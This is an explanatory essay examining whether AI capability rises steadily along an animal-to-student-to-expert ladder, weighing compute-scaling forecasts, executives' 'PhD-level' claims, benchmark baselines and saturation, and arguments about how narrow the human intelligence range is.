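# Does AI rise steadily through animal, student and expert levels?

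## What the ladder is and what it claims

A human-comparison ladder is a ranking of minds, from animals through children and students to experts, on which people place AI systems. It is usually drawn as a line or staircase that rises from a mouse or an ant near the bottom, through a chimpanzee and an ordinary person, to Albert Einstein. AI systems appear along the same line with dates, and the line often continues a few years into the future. Each named level, such as "mouse" or "high school student", is a rung. The writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks the drawing is a mistake, described it in 2017 on his site The Technium as having a small animal at one end, a genius at the other, and intelligence rising between them like loudness in decibels.

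The rungs differ from one author to the next. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, used animals and ranked his own laboratory's robots with guppies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a TED talk that Peter Haas (2015) quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, started with a mouse and moved up through a chimpanzee and a "village idiot" to the physicist Ed Witten. Tim Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a post on his blog Wait But Why, drew a staircase with ants, chimpanzees and people on the lower steps and future machines above them. Urban wrote, in a passage reproduced in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), that a machine near the top would be to people as people are to ants.

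School levels came later, with language models. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected models to be something like a PhD or an expert by 2027. He called the comparison "difficult and flawed" but made it anyway because he found it informative.

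AI companies have since extended the labels to PhD level and beyond. OpenAI presented GPT-5 in 2025 as having PhD-level intelligence, and critics mocked it for that, according to *Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists*, from the Bulgarian outlet Dir.bg. A few months later, Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science team, said the models were "no longer just better than 90% of grad students", according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. The newest claim dates from 2 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at an oil-industry conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientist at the start of the year, "and now it's mostly smarter than them", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. Dir.bg pointed out that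 Altman offered no concrete evidence for the ranking.

### Four claims in one drawing

Anyone who draws the ladder and expects readers to take it literally commits to four separate claims:

1. AI ability is one quantity, so a single point on a line can stand for a whole system.
2. AI systems pass the rungs in the order on the page, mouse before chimpanzee and schoolchild before professor.
3. The gaps on the page match the real gaps in ability.
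4. The pace is steady, so the next rung should take about as long as the last one did.

The ladder's most important claim is that intelligence is one quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this the linear model, the assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent on a single dimension. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. People who predict an explosion of machine intelligence often rely on this model as much as people who predict a slow climb, because intelligence can't be plotted against time without an ordered scale.

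Progress in mathematics partly supports the claim about order. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* follows OpenAI's models from grade-school word problems to the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, then to high-school competitions and, by autumn 2026, to open research problems. A gifted child would meet them in the same order. But around the time a model scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT section, AI tools were still notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", which a seven-year-old can count correctly.

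In his Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander compares two drawings of the ladder that have the same rungs in the same order but different gaps between them. One spaces mouse, chimpanzee, average person and Einstein roughly equally. The other, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts mouse and chimpanzee very far apart and the average person and Einstein almost together. The two drawings lead to very different forecasts.

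### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

To place a system on a rung, researchers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they use to compare AI systems. To turn a benchmark score into a rung, they also need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. This can involve as little as one test and one group of people. On OpenAI's early grade-school test, children between nine and twelve scored 60% and the model scored 55%. On that basis, Mint reported that AI was nearly as smart as a bunch of kids in elementary school.

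Where a model ranks depends on which people it is compared with. GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Decoder gives the expert baseline as around 70%, while Aschenbrenner put PhDs answering in their own subject at about 80%. He added that PhDs from other sciences barely beat random guessing, even with Google and more than half an hour. A model scoring 75% would therefore be above The Decoder's expert baseline, below Aschenbrenner's, and far above PhDs from other sciences. GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI, which is higher than all three. A test's label also doesn't determine who can pass it. The MATH benchmark draws on high-school competition problems, but a computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored 40% on it.

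The bottom of the scale can be just as much a product of design. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, excluded every submission that the AI models of the day could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 stumped the models, and reviewers cut those down further. The best model at launch scored 8.3%, partly because of this filter, so the score does not measure how far the model was from human experts, who score around 90% in their own fields.

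Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Their scores then show only a minimum level of ability. MMLU, a broad exam from 2020 whose creators hoped it would last, saturated in three years, with top models at about 90% by Aschenbrenner's account. Transformer's *Going in blind* quotes Anthropic as saying in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current tests of hacking ability, and that the company could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

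People can disagree even about whether a benchmark is saturated. ARC-AGI-3 asks systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, and its human baseline includes the number of actions people need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with a software layer unavailable to rival developers, and 62.7% with the neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The organisers said that saturating their benchmark would not prove general intelligence anyway, because its closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

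When models score near the maximum on a test, someone writes a harder one, and scores start low again. OpenAI did this for science with FrontierScience, on which GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on research tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Subtracting that 25% from the same model's 92% on GPQA does not give a meaningful distance, so joining results from successive tests into one line requires a further statistical argument.

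### Why "steady" needs a unit

Suppose a train passes Ashby at noon, Barton at one o'clock and Corley at two. We can't tell from these times whether it kept a steady speed, because we also need the distances between the stations. If the stations are 50 kilometres apart, the train averaged the same speed in both hours. If Barton is 10 kilometres past Ashby and Corley is another 90 kilometres on, it went nine times as fast in the second hour.

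The list of stations is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. Kilometre posts along the track form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius works this way too: the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. (It still does not make 20 degrees "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Talk of an AI "twice as smart" as a person has the same trouble.)

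The ladder, as people usually draw it, gives the order of the rungs but not the distances between them. Alexander uses a timeline in which AI reaches the mouse in 2020, the chimpanzee in 2030, the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If those rungs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, AI gains one unit a decade, which is a steady pace. If they are numbered 1, 50, 99 and 100, AI gains 49 units in each of the first two decades and only one in the third, so progress nearly stalls. If AI instead kept up its early pace on the second numbering, it would cover the last unit, from average person to Einstein, in under eleven weeks. The order of the rungs gives no reason to prefer either numbering. Until somebody sets the distances using a measure that doesn't come from the ladder itself, neither "steady progress" nor "accelerating" has a definite meaning.

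One such measure is the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size of its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to human (5 units) is more than double the step from mouse to chimpanzee (2 units). By division, it is smaller, a factor of three against a factor of five. Numbers alone may therefore not settle the argument, and Alexander admits that he does not know which method to use.

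Both axes are logarithmic in the chart of brains and computers in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions (10, 20, 30). Each division on this chart is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

If a quantity starts at A and its logarithm rises by k every year, then after t years

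log₁₀ y = log₁₀ A + kt, which is the same as y = A × 10^(kt).

The left-hand equation describes a straight line. In the right-hand equation, the quantity is multiplied by the same number, 10^k, every year. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computation behind leading AI systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which makes k 0.5 and the yearly multiplier about 3.2. A quantity that starts at 1 therefore grows to about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100 over four years. The line stays straight even though the quantity grows by about 2 units in the first year and about 68 in the fourth.

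He writes that his forecast only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph". Those lines show effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Reading a student's level off the same graph also requires assuming that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds a similar amount of ability.

Something like that premise can be checked in the narrow field of chess, where ratings form a kind of interval scale in which a given gap in points means the same expected share of wins at any level. Moravec traced computer players from a rating of 800 in 1956, which he labelled "infant", to over 2,700 and the world championship in 1997. Meanwhile, the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-million-fold, or seven OOMs. That is roughly 270 points per OOM if the extra searching explains the whole gain, though Moravec also credited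 better ideas and stored openings. Each tenfold increase in search went with a close to constant gain in rating, but there is no agreed rating of this kind for minds in general.

### What people use it for

The oldest use of the ladder is to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters estimate what the human rung requires, measure how fast machines are climbing, and project when they will reach it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts his own attempts. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought it would take about twenty years and a supercomputer. By the mid-1980s he expected it in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Meanwhile, his estimate of the human rung itself, the computing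 power of a human brain, rose from one trillion operations a second to a hundred trillion.

Others use the ladder as a warning. Bostrom argued in the TED talk that AI might take many years to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Ed Witten moments later. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes him as saying, "The train doesn't stop at humanville station". Governments are part of the audience for such warnings. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists GPT-4's "high schooler" rating as the first leap of faith in Aschenbrenner's argument. It cautions that an imminent date for superintelligence could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers.

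Writers draw reassurance from the ladder less often. Alexander does so by supposing that the human range, the span between the weakest and strongest human performers, is enormous compared with the distance from mouse to chimpanzee. AI moving at a constant rate would then need decades to cross it. But he adds that if evolution produced such a large range so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up, which would be bad news.

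### Three views

People who expect a steady climb accept all four claims, at least as a working approximation, and Aschenbrenner makes their case most clearly. A second group, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, agrees that the levels lie on a single line in this order but thinks the spacing is badly wrong. They see the human range as a thin band that AI could cross very fast.

The third view is that there is no single ladder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold it on philosophical grounds. Expertium (2025) argues for it in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Expertium came to this view after asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, even though the model can write code and speak dozens of languages.

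Someone who rejects the ladder can still make an alarming forecast. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that intelligence is not a simple quantity but reply that humans still outclass chimpanzees. In the discussion under Expertium's post, one reader predicted that AI would go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and said this would make the one-line graph good enough. When the reader asked whether Expertium doubted the forecast or only the graph, Expertium said it was the graph.

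## The case for a steady climb

People who expect a steady climb mostly start from the growth in computation and add the comparison with schoolchildren later. They argue that each generation of models uses more computation and gets better at nearly everything, so the next generation should improve by a similar amount. Aschenbrenner (2024) made this argument at length in *Situational Awareness* and concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

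To reach this conclusion, he estimated the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and described how much better GPT-4 was. He then assumed that a similar increase over the following four years would bring a similar improvement.

### From preschooler to high schooler

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because its occasional coherent paragraph would have been impressive from a child that age. It could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3, the elementary schooler, could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 could write and debug code, work through difficult competition mathematics and outscore the vast majority of high schoolers on the SAT and on AP exams, which American pupils take for college credit.

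This way of grading is generous to the model because it compares the model's best results with what would impress us in a child. It leaves out the many ordinary things a preschooler can do that GPT-2 could not.

Aschenbrenner also said the models were advancing roughly three times as fast as a child develops. A child takes thirteen years to grow from four to seventeen, and the models had made comparable progress in four. Another four years at that rate would bring them to the equivalent of age thirty, which is about right for someone with a PhD. But people change far more between four and seventeen than between seventeen and thirty, so years of age are a poor measure of gains in ability.

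### Counting the orders of magnitude

Researchers measure raw training computation, the first part of effective compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Situational Awareness takes its estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Dividing these estimates gives the increases in the last column.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
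|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | about 75-fold (1.9 OOMs) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 27-fold to 133-fold (1.4 to 2.1 OOMs) |

The step to GPT-3 was unusually quick because OpenAI went from running a small experiment to using a whole data centre. The long-run rate was 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

The second part is better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as one OOM of effective compute. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, researchers gained about 0.5 OOMs a year this way between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, although Aschenbrenner warned that the error bars were wider and that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing the relevant details.

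The sum is then easy:

0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM a year, and 4 years × 1 OOM = 4 OOMs, or 10⁴ = 10,000-fold.

Aschenbrenner's headline figure is ten times larger. He expected an increase of about 100,000-fold, or five OOMs, by the end of 2027, within a range of three to six. The difference comes largely from his assumption about spending. He thought two more OOMs of raw computation were very likely, and three were plausible if somebody built a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. His best guess for algorithms was two OOMs, so a total of five requires that cluster.

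This matters because he forecast a second jump as large as the first, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he estimated took 4.5 to 6 OOMs. The two long-run rates add up to four OOMs, which is short of even the low end of that range. His forecast therefore needs investment to grow faster than its long-run trend, as it did between 2019 and 2023.

Training data was another possible limit. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Academic work suggested that repeating the same text stops helping after about sixteen passes. Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories would probably find a way around the shortage, but he acknowledged "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

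### Where the school levels enter

The argument so far is only about the amount of computation. To reach a conclusion about what a model can do, it needs two more premises: that performance rises predictably with effective compute, and that the rise corresponds to some number of school years.

Evidence supports the first. Aschenbrenner combined published scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to its size and training, with later estimates, and found a consistent trend across more than 15 orders of magnitude. OpenAI had also shown smooth improvement on coding problems over six orders of magnitude, measured by mean log pass rate. Aschenbrenner remarked that seeing such trends usually depends on finding the right graph.

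The mean log pass rate is the logarithm of the model's probability of solving each problem, averaged over the problems. Suppose that on one problem the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then 100% over four OOMs of effective compute. The base-10 logarithm rises by one each time, which makes a straight line. Someone using the model would see almost nothing but failures at the first three levels, occasional success at the fourth, and success every time at the fifth. The line is useful for predicting when the model will succeed, but it can't show whether ability grew steadily, because the line is straight only because of the logarithm.

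No measurement supports the second premise. Situational Awareness labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then uses the distance between them as the unit for the next jump. Nobody has measured how far above a high schooler that distance reaches, so the computation can't show whether the jump ends at a PhD student or well short of one. Situational Awareness is fairly open about this, and describes the extrapolation from OOMs to capabilities as rough and qualitative.

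### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress, which the graph doesn't show, is "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. One example is letting a model work through a mathematics problem step by step instead of answering immediately. He estimated that this helped as much on such problems as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. Another example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. People liked a small model trained this way about as much as one over a hundred times larger without that training.

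Aschenbrenner's clearest example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On its set of multi-step tasks, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5%. The released version, which had further training, scored 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software raised the score to nearly 40%. The original training run was the same in all three cases, so the computation it used can't explain the nearly eightfold difference in score.

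He expected the largest gain of this kind to come from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently were equivalent to a few minutes' work, and millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training computation. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude of extra thinking would be worth about three of training, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

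Unhobbling strengthens the case for rapid progress because it adds gains on top of the compute trend. It supports the claim that progress is steady less, because Aschenbrenner could not put these gains on the same scale as the others. It also makes the school labels very hard to test. He wrote that GPT-4's "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that hobbling caused most of its limitations. If every success counts towards a model's level and most failures count as hobbling, it is hard to think of a result that would lower that level.

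### What laboratory leaders say

Executives were using similar labels at about the same time. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that AI might show PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the coming years (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She said GPT-3 was perhaps at a toddler's level and GPT-4 was more like a smart high schooler (quoted in Digital Trends). When pressed for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", which pointed to the end of 2025 (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*).

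A columnist in the college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wished the moderator had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" even means.

Sam Altman declared that AI had reached PhD level a few months earlier than Murati had predicted, and he didn't limit the claim to specific tasks as she had. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to the transcript on Coconote. He had been a little more careful in an earlier briefing, where he said that GPT-5 was the first model that really *felt* like talking to such an expert, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands".

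Side by side, the grades agree on the direction and on little else:

| Speaker | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Elementary schooler | Smart high schooler | PhD or expert by the end of 2027 |
| Murati, June 2024 | Toddler | Smart high schooler | PhD for specific tasks in about 18 months |
| Altman, August 2025 | High school student | College student | PhD-level expert in anything (GPT-5) |

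All three are comparing the same two models, released about three years apart. If a toddler is two and a smart high schooler is seventeen, Murati's comparison implies a gain of fifteen years. Aschenbrenner's implies about nine, taking an elementary schooler to be eight, and Altman's implies about four. The estimated speed of the climb therefore varies almost fourfold depending on who makes the comparison, and two of the three people were selling the models.

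Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the clearest recent statement of the steady view in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD and professional work, and they had gone further in programming. He called the frontier "a little bit uneven".

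The same month, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that AI systems had struggled with high-school mathematics at the time of his last visit, "a little over a year ago", and could now do research-level work, according to The Tribune's *India's leadership in sovereign AI great to watch* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his earlier grades, because GPT-4, which he had graded as a college student, was already well over a year old by that previous visit. Both remarks may be fair, since a model can chat like an undergraduate and still be bad at algebra, but a single level can't describe both abilities.

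In the same speech, Altman moved on from school levels and said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, as reported in Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data*. The capacity inside data centres depends on how many copies of a model are running as well as on how clever each one is.

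### One hard test after another

Benchmarks provide better evidence than the grades, since anyone can see what the questions were. When the MATH benchmark of high-school competition problems came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it, and its creators doubted that building bigger models alone would be a practical way to do much better. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%, according to Situational Awareness. To reach 50%, the model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer.

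Scores on GPQA, the PhD-level science test, also rose. In 2024 Aschenbrenner put the leading score at about 60% and expected models to master the test within a generation or two. GPT-5 Pro scored 88.4% in August 2025 (Stark Insider, 2025), above both expert baselines given earlier.

SWE-bench is closer to a job. It gives a model a real problem from a software project, then runs automatic tests to check whether the model's fix works. In 2024 GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on its own and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a system that let it plan and use tools. Stark Insider reported that GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025, though on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had screened for quality. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the change of problems is unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to about three-quarters in little more than a year.

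In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and the leading models' training data also included some of the benchmark's problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

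The audit's figures imply at least 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, or about 16%. A model that fixed every problem correctly, without guessing what the faulty tests required, could score as low as 84%, so differences between models near the top mean almost nothing. GPT-5's 74.9% is below that level, so the faulty tests don't explain away the earlier climb. Prior exposure to the problems is the more serious worry, because it can raise a score at any level. Aschenbrenner had assured readers in 2024 that the big laboratories keep test questions out of their training data, but they evidently failed to do so for this benchmark.

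Humanity's Last Exam shows a different problem with using these curves to measure the pace of AI progress. It includes only questions that the models of the day got wrong, so a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes would probably get some of them right. Part of any quick early rise on a test made this way therefore comes from how the questions were chosen, and the number of benchmarks that models beat each year does not measure pace.

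The order in which models master tests is more informative. Models had passed 90% on MATH when they were still at about 60% on GPQA and GPT-4 on its own was at 2% on SWE-bench. They have since done well on both of the harder tests, as we would expect if AI were climbing through levels. Judging whether the climb was steady requires putting different tests on a common scale, which Epoch AI attempts with its Capabilities Index.

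### Is GPT-4 a high schooler?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, replied the day after the essay came out. In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus (2024) denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high schooler. He wrote that it did some things better, some worse, and "very few reliably", and that he wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or grocery store worker even if it had a robot body. He added that smart high schoolers enter science fairs with original ideas, which as far as he knew GPT-4 did not do on its own.

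Kannegieter (2024) made a similar point about jobs in the Lawfare critique *AI Timelines and National Security*. He observed that few teenagers can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but almost any of them can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. He argued that putting people and models on the same axis hides these kinds of differences.

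Some of the examples are now out of date, which tends to happen to lists of things AI can't do. To show that models could not reason, Kannegieter cited the original ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. Two years later Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). But the complaint about the label doesn't depend on any particular list. GPT-4 was well above a high schooler at some tasks and well below at others, and averaging the two gives a level that describes neither.

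Marcus's more damaging objection was to the graph itself. It has effective compute on one vertical axis and school levels on the other, and he thought the relation between them was arbitrary, "verging on make-believe". Once someone lines up the two scales so that GPT-2 sits beside the preschooler and GPT-4 beside the high schooler, extending the line will reach the PhD level whatever the models are actually like.

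He also thought that progress had already slowed. GPT-4 existed by August 2022, and he couldn't think of a measure on which any 2024 model beat GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had beaten the best model of 2020. Aschenbrenner attributed the lull to the next generation of models still being in preparation. Later scores have fit Aschenbrenner's view better, but the pause shows that users can see progress in jumps and lulls even when computation grows smoothly.

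The best reply to these objections is to give up the label. Whatever school level GPT-4 matched, if any, it was far more capable than GPT-2 and had used thousands of times more computation, and further increases should still be expected to help. Amodei argues along these lines in Patel's interview. Since 2017 he has held that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly computation, plenty of broad and good data, long training, and a goal that can scale with all three. He says the pattern now extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training time.

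I find no strong objection to that much in either critic.

 

Kannegieter comes closest, arguing that scale alone would not stop models from making things up, but he accepted that scale had already brought impressive gains.

The reply does weaken the school analogy, which implies that models learn as students do. In the interview, Patel pressed Amodei on why, if models are so capable, companies still pay to build special training exercises for ordinary office software. Amodei agreed that this was puzzling. Models train on trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees, and he suggested that their training falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution. While a bright high schooler can earn a PhD by studying for some years, a model has so far needed another large round of training by its makers to reach the next level.

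Amodei's confidence also varies with the kind of task. He gave 90% odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected models to handle programming end to end in one or two. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. That doubt would be odd if PhD level were simply the next stage in a steady climb.

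Giving up the label also means giving up the date attached to it. Aschenbrenner's forecast about the work of an AI researcher is unaffected, because people can check whether a model does a job without assigning it a school level. Time horizons offer another way to track such work. But the growth of effective compute doesn't determine how many OOMs separate a high schooler from a PhD. The gap could be four OOMs or a tenth of one. At one OOM a year, the first would take four years to cross and the second about five weeks.

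## The view that the human range is a narrow band

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people differ very little from one another in intelligence compared with how much they differ from animals. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal only with human minds in everyday life. His own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the low end, with the last two close together, and extends far past Einstein.

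He argues this because the two men have almost the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compared any genetic differences between them to engine tweaks. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. A reader pointed out in the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias that a mouse has all three of those brain parts too, which makes the shared anatomy less decisive.

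The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, so he expected to find those on the right. He admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

The essay gives no dates. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, Nick Bostrom used the spacing to forecast that AI would need years of work to reach each of the lower levels but only moments to go from the village idiot to Ed Witten. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, adds that this last step might take people by surprise, because if they see every system below human level as simply stupid, they may not notice how fast such systems are improving.

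Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress, wrote in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that, on this view, AI would not spend years being employable but limited, or competent but never worth promoting. She called the argument "superficially plausible". Language models have now spent more than three years in roughly that condition, useful at work but in need of supervision, which counts against the most sudden version of the forecast.

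### The same pace on two scales

Scott Alexander put numbers on the argument in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He imagined a scale a little like IQ, on which a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Computers match the rat in 2020 and gain two points a year, so they reach a score of s in the year

2020 + (s − 10) / 2.

The FAQ's dates are five years too late from the chimpanzee onwards, but this doesn't change the argument. The table gives the corrected dates, then shows what happens if the village idiot moves to 99 and Einstein to 101.

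| Level | Alexander's score | Year reached | Respaced score | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 10 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2030 | 30 | 2030 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2045 | 99 | mid-2064 |
| Average person | 100 | 2065 | 100 | 2065 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 101 | mid-2065 |

Computers gain two points a year on both scales, but they take 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the first and one year on the second. On the first scale, some people would still be cleverer than AI for fifty years after it matched the average person. Alexander imagined people using that time to test AI systems, reprogram them and build institutions. On the second scale, they would have six months. A year after matching Einstein, AI would be as far beyond him as he is beyond the village idiot.

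So someone can accept that AI progress is perfectly steady and still expect it to look like an explosion.

Alexander's revised scale was less extreme. He put the rat at 30, the chimpanzee at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On that scale, AI would cross the human range in five years. He based the spacing on evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million from chimpanzees to humans, while Einstein was a product of ordinary variation. But natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, so the time it took is a doubtful guide to how hard the same progress will be for engineers.

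### Distance in design and distance in ability

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon raised what is probably the central difficulty. She distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Chimpanzees and humans obviously differ much more in design than any two humans do. It is less clear that they differ much more in accomplishment, especially if we subtract one mind's achievements from another's instead of dividing them.

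Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but did not expect them to diverge much. A biased enough measure, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make any gap look enormous. He was interested in the ability behind the accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins were put in an asylum while the other did physics, their accomplishments would be very different even though they had the same mind.

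Another commenter suggested that both sides could be right. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, understood other people's motives, and absorbed the manners and beliefs of their culture. They are close together in those respects but may be very far apart in deliberate reasoning.

A forecaster needs to know how much work it takes to build a machine at each level. We can't learn that by studying brains, but in a few fields we can look at how long reaching each level has taken.

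### How long machines took

In 2020 AI Impacts worked out when programs first matched a human beginner and when they passed, or came close to passing, the best people.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957 to 2006 |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | about 1956 to 1994 |
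| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987 to 2017 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | over 14 years | 3 years | 2012 to 2015 |

Computers also took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020).

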